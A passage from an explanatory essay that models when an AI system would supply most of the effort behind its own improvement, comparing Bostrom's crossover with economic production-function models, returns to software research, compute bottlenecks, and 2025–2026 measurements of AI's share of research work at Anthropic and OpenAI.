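It is also unclear how to count work that the system pays for. Grace pointed out that a massive project might still trade with the rest of society and benefit mostly from other people's innovations, so it might not reach the crossover however fast it grew. Under Bostrom's definition, a chip designer's work is outside effort no matter who pays for it. Crediting the system with everything its earnings buy would instead allow a model that was useless at research to pass the crossover by answering customers'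 questions very profitably and paying for engineers.

### Work that people finished long ago

Bostrom's comparison leaves out work that is already finished. This is a large omission for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human text and code. Suppose a line of models supplies 60 of the 100 units of effort that go into improving it. If the text and code it learned from count as another 100 units, the models' share falls from 60% to 30%, and they would have to supply more than 140 units to pass the crossover.

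Leaving out text that people have already written makes sense if the question is whether progress would continue after people stopped working, because the text would still be there. Including it makes more sense if the question is who deserves the credit. But leaving it out can mislead even on the first question. Bostrom's machine that reads the Library of Congress in a few weeks improves a great deal in that time, and under his rule, none of that improvement counts as the writers' contribution. A system could pass the crossover while it was using up a library, and then need people to write more.

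New material is a simpler case. People who write worked solutions or grade a model's answers, so that developers can train the next model on them, are contributing outside effort now. Benthall gave a reason to think that a system will always need something from beyond itself. He took prediction as an essential part of intelligence and considered an idealised reasoner that starts with some assumptions about what is likely and revises them as evidence comes in. Such a reasoner can improve in four ways:

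- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- Better starting assumptions would help, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because by definition they come before any evidence.
- It can get better data, for which Benthall found no upper limit, but it has to interact with the world to get them.

He concluded that a system could not get very far by changing its own algorithms, and that it would mainly need better hardware and data. How hard these are to get depends on the system's surroundings as well as its intelligence.

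Benthall's argument shows that there are ceilings, but not how far below them a given system is. A program that runs a thousand times slower than it could can improve a lot before it needs new chips. The rule that a reasoner cannot improve its own starting assumptions is also less strict for a line of models, since an AI can test many designs for its successor and keep the one that learns best. A system can also collect some kinds of data without people, for example by writing programs and running them to see which work, though probably on chips that somebody else made. The argument mostly concerns recalcitrance, and people remain in the comparison only where they supply the data or the machines.

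### A moving target

All these counts are for a single year, but outside effort changes over time. A commenter in the reading group's discussion pointed out that if civilization itself improves, through better technology or institutions, the crossover moves up while Bostrom's baselines and the level for strong superintelligence stay fixed. An AI could then reach strong superintelligence before the crossover, reversing the order on Bostrom's graph. Another reader thought the baselines should also rise as people's tools improve. That might restore Bostrom's order, but the baselines would no longer mark fixed levels of ability.

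Grace named other AI projects as a likely source of growth in outside contributions. They are part of the outside world for any one project, and they may be improving just as fast. If AI also made every kind of labour more productive, outside effort would rise across the whole economy. She asked whether anyone should expect a project to reach the crossover by default.

The additive model can show how much this matters. Let outside effort *E* grow at a steady rate *g*, and let *x* be the system's contribution divided by outside effort, *sI*/*E*, so that the crossover is at *x* = 1. Then

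d*x*/d*t* = *s*/*R* − (*g* − *s*/*R*)*x*

Here *s*/*R* is the rate at which the system would grow if it had only its own effort. If *g* is larger than this, *x* stops changing when it reaches (*s*/*R*)/(*g* − *s*/*R*). The system's share of all effort, *x*/(1 + *x*), then settles at

*s*/(*Rg*)

The system passes the crossover only if this is more than one half, so *g* must be less than twice *s*/*R*. With the earlier numbers, *s*/*R* is 0.1 a year, so the limit for *g* is 0.2 a year. The table starts again from *I* = 1 and *E* = 10.

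| Growth of outside effort, *g* (per year) | Share the system approaches | Years to crossover | Capability after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 71 |
| 0.15 | 67% | 12.8 | 261 |
| 0.2 | 50% | never | 480 |
| 0.3 | 33% | never | 1,990 |

At *g* = 0.3, outside effort doubles every 2.3 years, and the system does about a third of the work for as long as that growth lasts. Yet after 20 years this system is about 28 times as capable as the one that passed the crossover in year six. If strong superintelligence were at *I* = 1,000, the system would reach it in the eighteenth year, with outsiders still doing two-thirds of the work. A late crossover, or none at all, therefore doesn't show that AI is improving slowly, since it can result from people or other AIs putting in more and more effort.

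No project can keep doubling its outside help every few years, because money, engineers and electricity eventually run short. Once *g* has stayed below 0.2 for long enough, the system passes the crossover. Growing outside effort is therefore more likely to delay the crossover than to prevent it, at least while recalcitrance is constant.

Other recalcitrance curves change this result. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, the system's own growth rate keeps rising until it exceeds any fixed *g*, so the crossover always happens. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the system can pass the crossover and later drop back. For example, if *I* and *E* both start at 10, *R* = *I*, and outside effort grows at 0.05 a year, the system's share of the work rises to about 62% after 13 years and then falls. A little over 40 years after the crossover, outsiders are again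 doing most of the work.

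## Economic models separate two thresholds, 2017 to 2025

Every calculation so far has added the AI's effort to everyone else's, so ten engineers and an AI that does the work of ten engineers count as twenty. Economists who model research usually use a production function instead, which is a formula that calculates output from the amounts of several inputs. For AI research, the main inputs are human labour, AI labour and computing power (compute). One input can sometimes replace another, as when an AI writes a program that an engineer would otherwise have written, but sometimes the inputs depend on each other, as when a team has a promising idea but no free chips to test it on.

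Adding the inputs is correct only in the special case where they are perfect substitutes. In other cases, "most of the effort" can mean at least two things, and whether a system has passed the crossover can depend on which meaning is used.

### Two answers from one formula

Suppose the pace of research is

pace = *H*^0.6 × *A*^0.4

where *H* is human input and *A* is AI input. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Keep *H* fixed at 1, and let *A* also start at 1, which stands for the ordinary software that researchers had before AI began to help. The pace is then 1.

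If *A* rises to 1,000, the pace rises about 16-fold, and returning *A* to 1 would cut it by 94%. That 94% is the counterfactual share, 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the factor by which the pace has risen. By this measure, the crossover comes when the pace has doubled, at *A* = 5.7.

Measuring contribution by factor share gives a different answer. An input's factor share is the percentage rise in output divided by the percentage rise in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. In this formula it equals the exponent, so AI's factor share is 40% whether *A* is 1 or 1,000, and the crossover never comes by this measure.

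The counterfactual share measures how much of the present pace depends on the AI gains made so far, while the factor share measures how much the next gain will add. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a laboratory buys its inputs at the lowest total cost, each input's factor share equals its share of spending. An outsider with access to the laboratory's accounts could then calculate AI's factor share, but laboratories have published almost nothing on how much they spend running AI for their own research.

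By the same counterfactual measure, cutting human input a thousandfold would slow the pace 63-fold, a loss of 98%. The 94% loss for the AI and the 98% loss for people add up to far more than 100%.

How far the readings diverge depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, production can rely increasingly on the plentiful input, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits output. The table keeps the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and changes only the elasticity.

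| Elasticity of substitution | Pace at *A* = 1,000 | Loss if *A* returns to 1 | AI's factor share at *A* = 1,000 | Crossover, counterfactual reading | Crossover, factor-share reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 40% | 0.07% | never | never |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 16 | 94% | 40% | *A* = 5.7 | never |
| 2 | 176 | 99.4% | 95% | *A* = 4.1 | *A* = 2.25 |
| Infinite (adding) | 401 | 99.8% | 99.9% | *A* = 3.5 | *A* = 1.5 |

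With an elasticity of 0.5, the human input keeps the pace below 1.67 no matter how much AI is added. AI's factor share falls almost to zero because more AI barely increases the pace. With perfect substitutes, the two readings differ only because returning *A* to 1 leaves some AI input in place. Removing all of it would put both crossovers at 1.5, which is why the distinction did not matter in the additive model.

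At the other extreme, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, say one human decision for every experiment an AI runs. Removing either input stops the research, so each has a counterfactual share of 100%, as with Lenat and EURISKO. Factor shares don't divide the credit well either. They give all of it to whichever side supplies the scarcer input, or none to either side if the inputs exactly match, because then 1% more of one input alone achieves nothing. The credit could be split equally, but nothing about the work favours that over another split.

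### Tasks and weak links

AI can take over some parts of research before others. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled research as a large set of tasks, such as analysing data, solving equations and running experiments. Machines do the tasks that people have learned to automate, and researchers do the rest. They assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so each task needs the others. They considered this the natural case because with an elasticity above one, buying more machines would produce explosive growth even if nobody automated another task.

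A strict version of this model connects automation to the crossover. Suppose research needs every task in equal measure, and machines do their tasks as fast as anyone wants. If they take over half of the tasks, the same people can spend twice as long on each of the others, and the pace doubles. In general, automating a fraction *f* of the work gives

*m* = 1/(1 − *f*)

so the counterfactual share is simply *f*. The crossover comes when AI has taken over half of what used to fill researchers' time. Yet AI's factor share is zero throughout, because people are the bottleneck and more AI on tasks that it already does would not help.

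Aghion and colleagues found a milder form of this gap when they simulated a whole economy. Machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until almost none were left for people. Yet the machines' share of income settled at about a third, because the tasks they did became cheap while the few that still needed people stayed expensive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls tasks that are hard to automate "weak links" and notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

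The 2017 model also shows when automating research changes the growth rate. Let *Z* be the stock of ideas, and let

d*Z*/d*t* = *Z*^φ × *F*(machines, researchers)

The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, each idea makes the next easier to find, and if it is negative, harder. Automating one batch of tasks speeds up research for a while, but as long as φ is below one, the long-run growth rate stays the same because the remaining researchers again limit progress. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, growth can be permanently higher, since a fixed number of researchers concentrates on ever fewer tasks. If machines do every task and φ is positive, the stock of ideas becomes infinite in finite time.

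### From 20% of the work to all of it

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines how long AI might take to go from doing a small part of the work to doing all of it. Davidson assumed that AI capabilities rise continuously as developers find better algorithms and train AI systems with more compute, so no single breakthrough separates weak AI from strong. The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

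Davidson's two main milestones are AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted about three years between them and significantly superhuman AI within another year. Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff.

If AI research followed the same schedule, the strict task model would give a speed-up of 1.25 at the 20% milestone and put the crossover at 50%, within the three years. But Davidson's percentages cover the whole economy, and AI research could be automated earlier or later than the average job. They also measure only what AI can do, and an AI that can do half of the researchers' work contributes nothing until somebody runs it on that work with enough chips.

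### When each improvement speeds up the next

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that schedule is complete, so that AI can do every task in AI research. They hold the amount of hardware fixed and ask whether improvements in software alone would come faster and faster.

Their toy model begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. Each further doubling of efficiency takes more papers, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast that number grows. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and a little over 1, and continuing the pattern makes efficiency infinite eight months after the start. The dividing line is where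 the number of papers needed doubles each time, because the number of AIs doubles too and every doubling takes the same time.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. A capability improvement counts as a doubling if it raises AI's output of useful thought as much as doubling its efficiency would. With research fully automated and hardware fixed, each software doubling takes

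2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, so each doubling of cumulative research input must more than double software efficiency. At exactly one, growth stays exponential, and below one it slows.

This is a stricter test of acceleration than a rising number of units per year. The additive model with constant recalcitrance would fail it, because its percentage growth slowed. In terms of recalcitrance, the returns *r* are 1 when recalcitrance is constant, ½ when it rises in proportion to capability, and infinite in Bostrom's explosive case, where it falls in inverse proportion to capability.

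Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research, by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in human effort behind them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of software = θ × *S*^(−β) × *E*^λ

Here *S* is software efficiency, *E* is current research effort, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. If λ is below one, doubling the number of current researchers less than doubles the pace of improvement, for instance because some of them duplicate one another's work. The returns, *r*, are λ/β. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch's central estimates for five fields, and the last column of the table below applies their condition to each.

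| Field | Estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability | 3.5 | 61% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |

Four of the five estimates are above one, but only slightly. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below one. That estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers, and it concerns how efficiently a system is trained, whereas the toy model depends on how efficiently the system runs afterwards. A rougher estimate for algorithms in general is about 4, because their efficiency improved by 28% a year while the computing workforce grew by about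 7%. Eth and Davidson advise treating that number especially cautiously.

They then raised their estimate of *r*. Better ways to use a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*, and capability gains that efficiency figures don't include might double it again. Their best guess was that *r* is between 1 and 4. Davidson had earlier estimated a higher *r*, about 7, for computer hardware.

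Other researchers have criticised the evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* blames the disagreement among experts on a lack of strong evidence and flawed data and models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that work better at larger scales. If so, counting researchers misses part of what produced the improvement. But Epoch considers some earlier analyses too conservative, so correcting the flaws would not necessarily lower *r*.

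### The compute bottleneck

The historical estimates come from a period when researchers had more compute every year, which let them run more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson treat this as the most important objection to their own argument. If the extra compute was responsible for much of the progress, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

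The objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of a production function. Labour easily replaced compute in the first, but the two were complements in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

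Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a training run needs half the compute, the same chips can perform twice as many runs. Developers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before experiments start and stop experiments once their results are clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments.

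The reply is strongest for experiments whose size stays the same. If researchers can test an idea only on a model that uses, say, a tenth of all their chips, they can run only ten such tests at once, however efficient their algorithms become. Eth and Davidson add another difficulty. Growing compute used to let researchers work at new scales, each with easy discoveries that nobody had looked for, and fixed hardware would provide no new scales. They lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, so their condition could fail.

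Training time might also limit an acceleration, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that efficiency gains can shorten training as well as improve the resulting model. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let developers train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. They think retraining is more likely to delay an acceleration than prevent it, if each run can be shorter than the last.

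The bottleneck also affects the crossover, because purchased chips count as outside effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI replaced every researcher in a laboratory and the split of spending stayed the same, AI labour's factor share would be about a third, so by that measure the laboratory would not have reached the crossover.

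### Why either threshold can come first

In these models, the crossover need not coincide with the start of self-sustaining acceleration. If AI does all the research in a laboratory and *r* is 0.7, each software doubling takes longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even so, Eth and Davidson point out that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they compare with the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

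Aghion and colleagues compare the same possibility to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman catches more but doesn't add any fish. If φ is negative because researchers have already found the easy ideas, an AI that replaces the researchers has to search among the hard ideas that remain.

The opposite order is possible too. Return to *H*^0.6 × *A*^0.4, with human input and hardware fixed, and let AI input grow in proportion to software. If *r* is 3, the growth rate of software is proportional to

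*S*^0.4 × *S*^(−1/3) = *S*^0.067

where the positive power comes from better AI researchers and the negative one from harder problems. The total is just above zero, so growth accelerates from the first day. At that point people have 60% of the factor share, and AI has yet to add anything to the pace. When AI passes the crossover on the counterfactual reading, at *A* = 5.7, software is already growing 12% faster than at the start. On the factor-share reading, people contribute most throughout.

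The same calculation gives a general rule for this kind of model. If AI's factor share is *a*, progress accelerates when

*a* × *r* > 1

If *r* is 3, a share of one third is enough. With the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, AI needs a share of about 71%, so the factor-share crossover at 50% comes first. The two thresholds coincide only if *r* is 2, and if *r* is below one, no share is large enough. In the chain-reaction picture, by contrast, the crossover always came first when outside effort was constant, because a single number, *k*, represented both *a* and *r*.

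Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form from a more general model. Their rough calibration puts present feedback below the threshold. The condition depends on the effect of the next improvement in AI, so AI's factor share matters more than its counterfactual share. If people had become the bottleneck, removing AI could halve a laboratory's pace even though feedback was very weak.

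An example from Aghion and colleagues goes further, with output becoming infinite in finite time while people still do part of the research. It uses a Cobb–Douglas economy in which machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and φ is one half. The explosion happens if a 1% increase in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. If machines do only 40% of the research tasks, the requirement rises to about 0.63%, so people can hold most of the factor share in research throughout the explosion. However, this economy keeps buying more machines with its growing output, so it doesn't show software improving on fixed hardware. The result also depends on an elasticity of one. Aghion and colleagues find that with a lower elasticity, an explosion requires machines to do every task.

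### Full automation is a third threshold

Full automation means that AI can do every task in AI research without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's argument as an example of treating full automation as enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation does not lead to acceleration in the case where *r* is 0.7, and it is not needed for acceleration in the case where *r* is 3.

Full automation does not have to come after the crossover either. In the strict task model it does, because AI passes the crossover when half of the work is automated. But Eth and Davidson consider a first generation of AI researchers that can do everything an expert does but is very expensive to run. If such a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. A larger human workforce would still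 contribute more until the AI became cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this case by counting research as automatable only when AI can match human researchers at equal cost. They add that people might keep their jobs even then, because of regulation or slow adoption.

Eth and Davidson expect the expensive period to be short. They estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. They roughly estimate that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. That would be an AI-attributable speed-up by a factor of 3 to 6, and a counterfactual share of 67% to 83%. The share is below 100%, even though AI would do all the work, because without it people could still do the research at the old pace.

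Full automation matters most when people are the only remaining bottleneck. In the strict task model, automating 99% of the work instead of 98% doubles the pace, and automating the last 1% removes the human limit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect recursive improvement to have its largest effects if AI can do all of AI research. They expect other limits to end any explosive growth long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when. In Eth and Davidson's scenario with fixed hardware, chips are one of those limits from the start.

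## Counting the research work that AI does, July 2025 to September 2026

Economists can estimate the pace of progress from AI's part in research, but they need a measure of that part first. From the summer of 2025, researchers and AI companies tried to measure it by counting hours, lines of code, tasks and agents. These are all easier to count than progress, but estimating the counterfactual share from any of them requires further assumptions.

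The simplest conversion uses the strict task model. Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI removes 80% of that, saving 32% of their total time. Researchers can then do the same work in 68% of the time, so the pace rises by a factor of 1/0.68, or 1.47. The counterfactual share equals the fraction of time saved, here 32%, so AI must remove half of all research time to reach the crossover.

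| What changes | Research time saved | Pace | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes 80% of coding time | 32% | 1.47 times | 32% |
| The same, but checking AI's code takes up a tenth of the old research time | 22% | 1.28 times | 22% |
| AI removes all coding time | 40% | 1.67 times | 40% |
| AI removes 80% of coding time and 30% of everything else | 50% | 2 times | 50% |

In this example, AI cannot reach the crossover through coding alone, however good its code is. The share of work that AI does also differs from the share of time it saves. If AI writes 80% of the code, but engineers spend half as long instructing the AI and checking its code as they would have spent writing that code themselves, it saves only 40% of coding time. That is 16% of research time, so research moves 1.19 times as fast.

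### A trial and several surveys

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves is to have people work both with and without it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did this in a randomized trial in early 2025. It took a group of open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

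If their tasks took 20% longer with AI, *m* was 0.83 and the counterfactual share was −20%, so they would have got more done without it. This is weak evidence about AI research in 2026, because the developers used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Kwa also attributes part of the slowdown, or of the misjudgement, to their inexperience with AI. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect matters more, because many later studies ask people how much AI helps them. A developer who reports a factor of 1.2 when the true one is 0.83 overstates it by a factor of about 1.4.

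METR could not run another randomized trial on later tools because, according to Kwa, developers preferred to use AI. He takes this as a sign that the help had become large, and notes that engineers and researchers in a METR survey put their own uplift, the factor by which AI raises their output, at around 2. The preference is some evidence of real gains, but people may also want AI because it makes work less tedious, and the developers in the first trial had believed in gains that did not exist.

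Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated an uplift of about 4 from Mythos Preview, the company's new Claude model, compared with having no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, called the overall claim plausible but expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's finding about developers. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

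*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a much lower outside guess. With low confidence, it put the speed-up of Anthropic's staff at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It added that well-informed employees who had thought about the matter would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Correcting for the bias in METR's trial would not close this gap, since dividing 4 by 1.4 still leaves about 2.8. But neither estimate comes from a controlled comparison, and the bias could be larger or smaller in a different workplace.

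### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

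Together, the two figures imply that Claude wrote at least 6.4 lines for every line that an engineer merged in 2024, so most of its code did not replace code that people used to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes may have been valuable, but they did not save anyone four years of research time. The 80% also can't be used directly in the task model, where the input is the share of the old work that AI has taken over.

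In July 2026, Kwa tried to work back from the eightfold figure to the uplift of Anthropic's researchers. He defined this as the factor by which all of them would have to speed up, on everything they do, to match the help they get from AI. His simplest calculation makes four assumptions:

- Before AI, researchers spent half of their time coding. This was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
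- A line of code is worth as much as it was before.
- AI helps with nothing except code.
- Researchers divide their time between coding and other work so as to get the most research done.

He then combined code and other work with a Cobb–Douglas function. If code output rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, research output rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83

The strict task model rules this out, because removing half of the work can at most double output. Kwa took the eightfold rise in code as a sign that researchers do not need code and other work in fixed proportions, because if they did, they could not have used more than twice as much code.

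He next varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the elasticity is low, researchers who can code faster move their time to the other work, which now limits them, so they merge eight times as much code only if AI has sped up coding enormously. If it is high, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase in merged code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding per hour | Time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
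|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two effects nearly cancel out. Kwa found that this happens when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, so the near-cancellation is partly a coincidence, because the factor here is 8. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers spend as little as 3.5% of their time coding, and took this as a reason to reject the lowest elasticities. An auditor could check how much time they spend coding without relying on self-reported productivity.

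### The dispute inside METR

The calculation is much more sensitive to its assumption that new lines are worth as much as old ones. Kwa tested several ways this assumption could fail. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than code that matters, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI might also use more lines for the same job. In METR's trial, ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for a factor of 1.83, from the middle of that range, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

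Concise code can also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate tools that they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies among a project's tasks. Researchers may also produce more code than is useful because having an AI write it is fun. Kwa thought all of these effects were possible, but that at least one would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2. His central estimate was about 2.5, though he said that others at METR disagreed.

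One of them, Nate Rush, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had changed his estimate too much because of a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of real code has grown only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also less sure about whom the figure covers. Kwa treated it as the average for everyone who had merged code in the past twelve months, while Anthropic wrote of the typical engineer. A few very prolific people could raise the average far above the typical engineer's figure.

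Some evidence favours Kwa. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and Kwa had heard that newer models were not much wordier, so wordiness probably explains little of the later increase. This is weaker evidence on whether the additional code was worth writing. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so his estimate is too low if AI also helps with other work. A 1.3-fold gain on all other work would raise the estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

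Even an uplift of 2.83 would not put AI past the crossover, because research also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals the speed-up of labour raised to the power 0.55, times the growth of compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, the formula gives the following pace of research for each estimate of uplift.

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Pace | Counterfactual share |
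|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 times | 21% |
| Rush's discounts in Kwa's formula | 1.6 | 1.29 times | 22% |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 times | 40% |
| Kwa's simplest calculation | 2.83 | 1.77 times | 44% |
| Uplift needed for the crossover | 3.52 | 2 times | 50% |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.14 times | 53% |

Only the staff poll gives a share above one half, and its method is the weakest. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to save about 72% of all research time, not just half, to double the pace of progress. Kwa also uses the difference between labour and overall pace to reconcile his result with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, which the company treats as a danger threshold. The formula's exponents are guesses, though, and if compute mattered less than they imply, Kwa's central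 estimate could be past the crossover.

Kwa adds that compute was tripling every year. By the same formula, the additional chips multiply research input by about 1.6 a year, a little less than the 1.77 from all the coding help in his simplest calculation. Chips that the laboratory buys count as outside effort, so the AI's contribution has to grow quickly just to keep its share.

### Tasks that Claude "leads"

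Code covers only part of research. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research at a leading company. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. Epoch grouped its own tasks into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and rated each from 0 to 5:

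| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy, for example for looking things up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
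| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work. The two accounts are consistent if that 90% includes the 26% that Claude leads. In that case, roughly 64% of the work is at level 3 and less than 10% is below it.

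The levels describe who directs and checks the work, not how much time AI saves. An AI could lead a task that a person would have finished in ten minutes, or do large chunks of one that would have taken weeks. To see how much this matters, suppose each task carries weight according to the time it used to take, and AI saves nothing on work below level 3. If AI saves 80% of the time on work that it leads and 50% where it collaborates, the time left is

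0.26 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.47

The pace then rises 2.1-fold and the counterfactual share is 53%. If AI saves 60% and 20% instead, 72% of the time is left, the pace rises 1.4-fold and the share is 28%. The published levels are compatible with both cases, so a laboratory with an index of 26% could be on either side of the crossover.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and noted that its own models had made the ratings, so Claude was judging work that Claude had done. Epoch had called its own ratings of the tasks quite subjective, and the line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely someone has to direct the AI. The rise since February may be more reliable than the level in August, if the raters applied the same standard to both months. But much of the work could have been just below level 4 in February, in which case a modest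 improvement would have raised much of it to level 4.

### An automated research intern

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company based the claim on its own measurements.

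OpenAI also counted hours. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. By running time alone, AI did about 76% of the work and had passed the crossover during the summer. But an agent can spend hours on a failed attempt, and several agents can work on a problem that one researcher would have solved alone. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at any one time in August is even harder to convert into a share of the work, because it doesn't measure what each agent achieved or what people would have done in its place.

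The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its compute had grown as well, so agents were not responsible for all of the increase. Several support teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. This decline is a stronger sign of time saved than the number of experiments.

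People still had to steer the agents. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and most research projects are much longer than that. An intervention might be a single sentence or an hour of repair, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the effort was human. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

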